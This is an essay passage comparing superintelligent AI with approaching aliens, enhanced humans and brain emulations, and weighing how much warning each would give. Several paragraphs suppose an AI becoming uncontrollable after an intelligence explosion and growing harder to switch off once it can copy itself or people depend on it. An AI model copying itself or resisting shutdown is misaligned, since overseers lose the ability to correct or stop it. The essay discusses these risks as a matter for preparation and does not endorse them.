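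Russell's comparison of superintelligent AI to approaching aliens works for preparation, because uncertainty about the date would be a poor excuse for ignoring either arrival. But aliens would already have their own goals and be on their way, whereas people are making the AI. TIME points out that Russell himself spent the first half of his career hastening its arrival.

People can influence an AI's values before it becomes powerful, even if they do not yet know how to do so reliably, but they could not influence an alien mind in this way. Enhanced people would start with human genes and a human upbringing, and an emulation would start with the character of the person it copied, if the copy was good enough. These starting points are more familiar, though humans can still be cruel or ambitious.

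Russell's aliens also give a definite warning. AI developers can test each new model, but an intelligence explosion might leave little time between a worrying result and a machine nobody could control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error, and that some measures, such as agreements to share power, would be feasible only if people started them beforehand. Enhanced children would give about two decades' warning. Emulation would probably give some warning too, since researchers would want to emulate a mouse before trying a human.

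How much warning we would get of aliens' arrival depends on how far away they are and how fast they travel. Suppose a civilisation 500 light years away sent us a message and set out towards us at the same moment. At half the speed of light, it would arrive 500 years after the message, but at 99% it would arrive only five years after. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the blog Shtetl-Optimized, raises this worry about Hanson's expanding aliens.

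If the aliens stayed at home, distance would protect us, and people could decline to reply or to run any program in the message. An AI would be on Earth from the start, probably with access to the same networks as its makers. But governments and companies can decide not to build it, whereas nobody could prevent Russell's visitors from arriving. They might also be able to switch off an early system, though this would be harder once it could copy itself or people depended on it.

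Enhanced people would have the same right to live as anyone else, so a society that regretted creating them could only stop creating more. An emulation could be paused and restored from a saved copy, but if it were conscious, switching it off for good might amount to killing someone.
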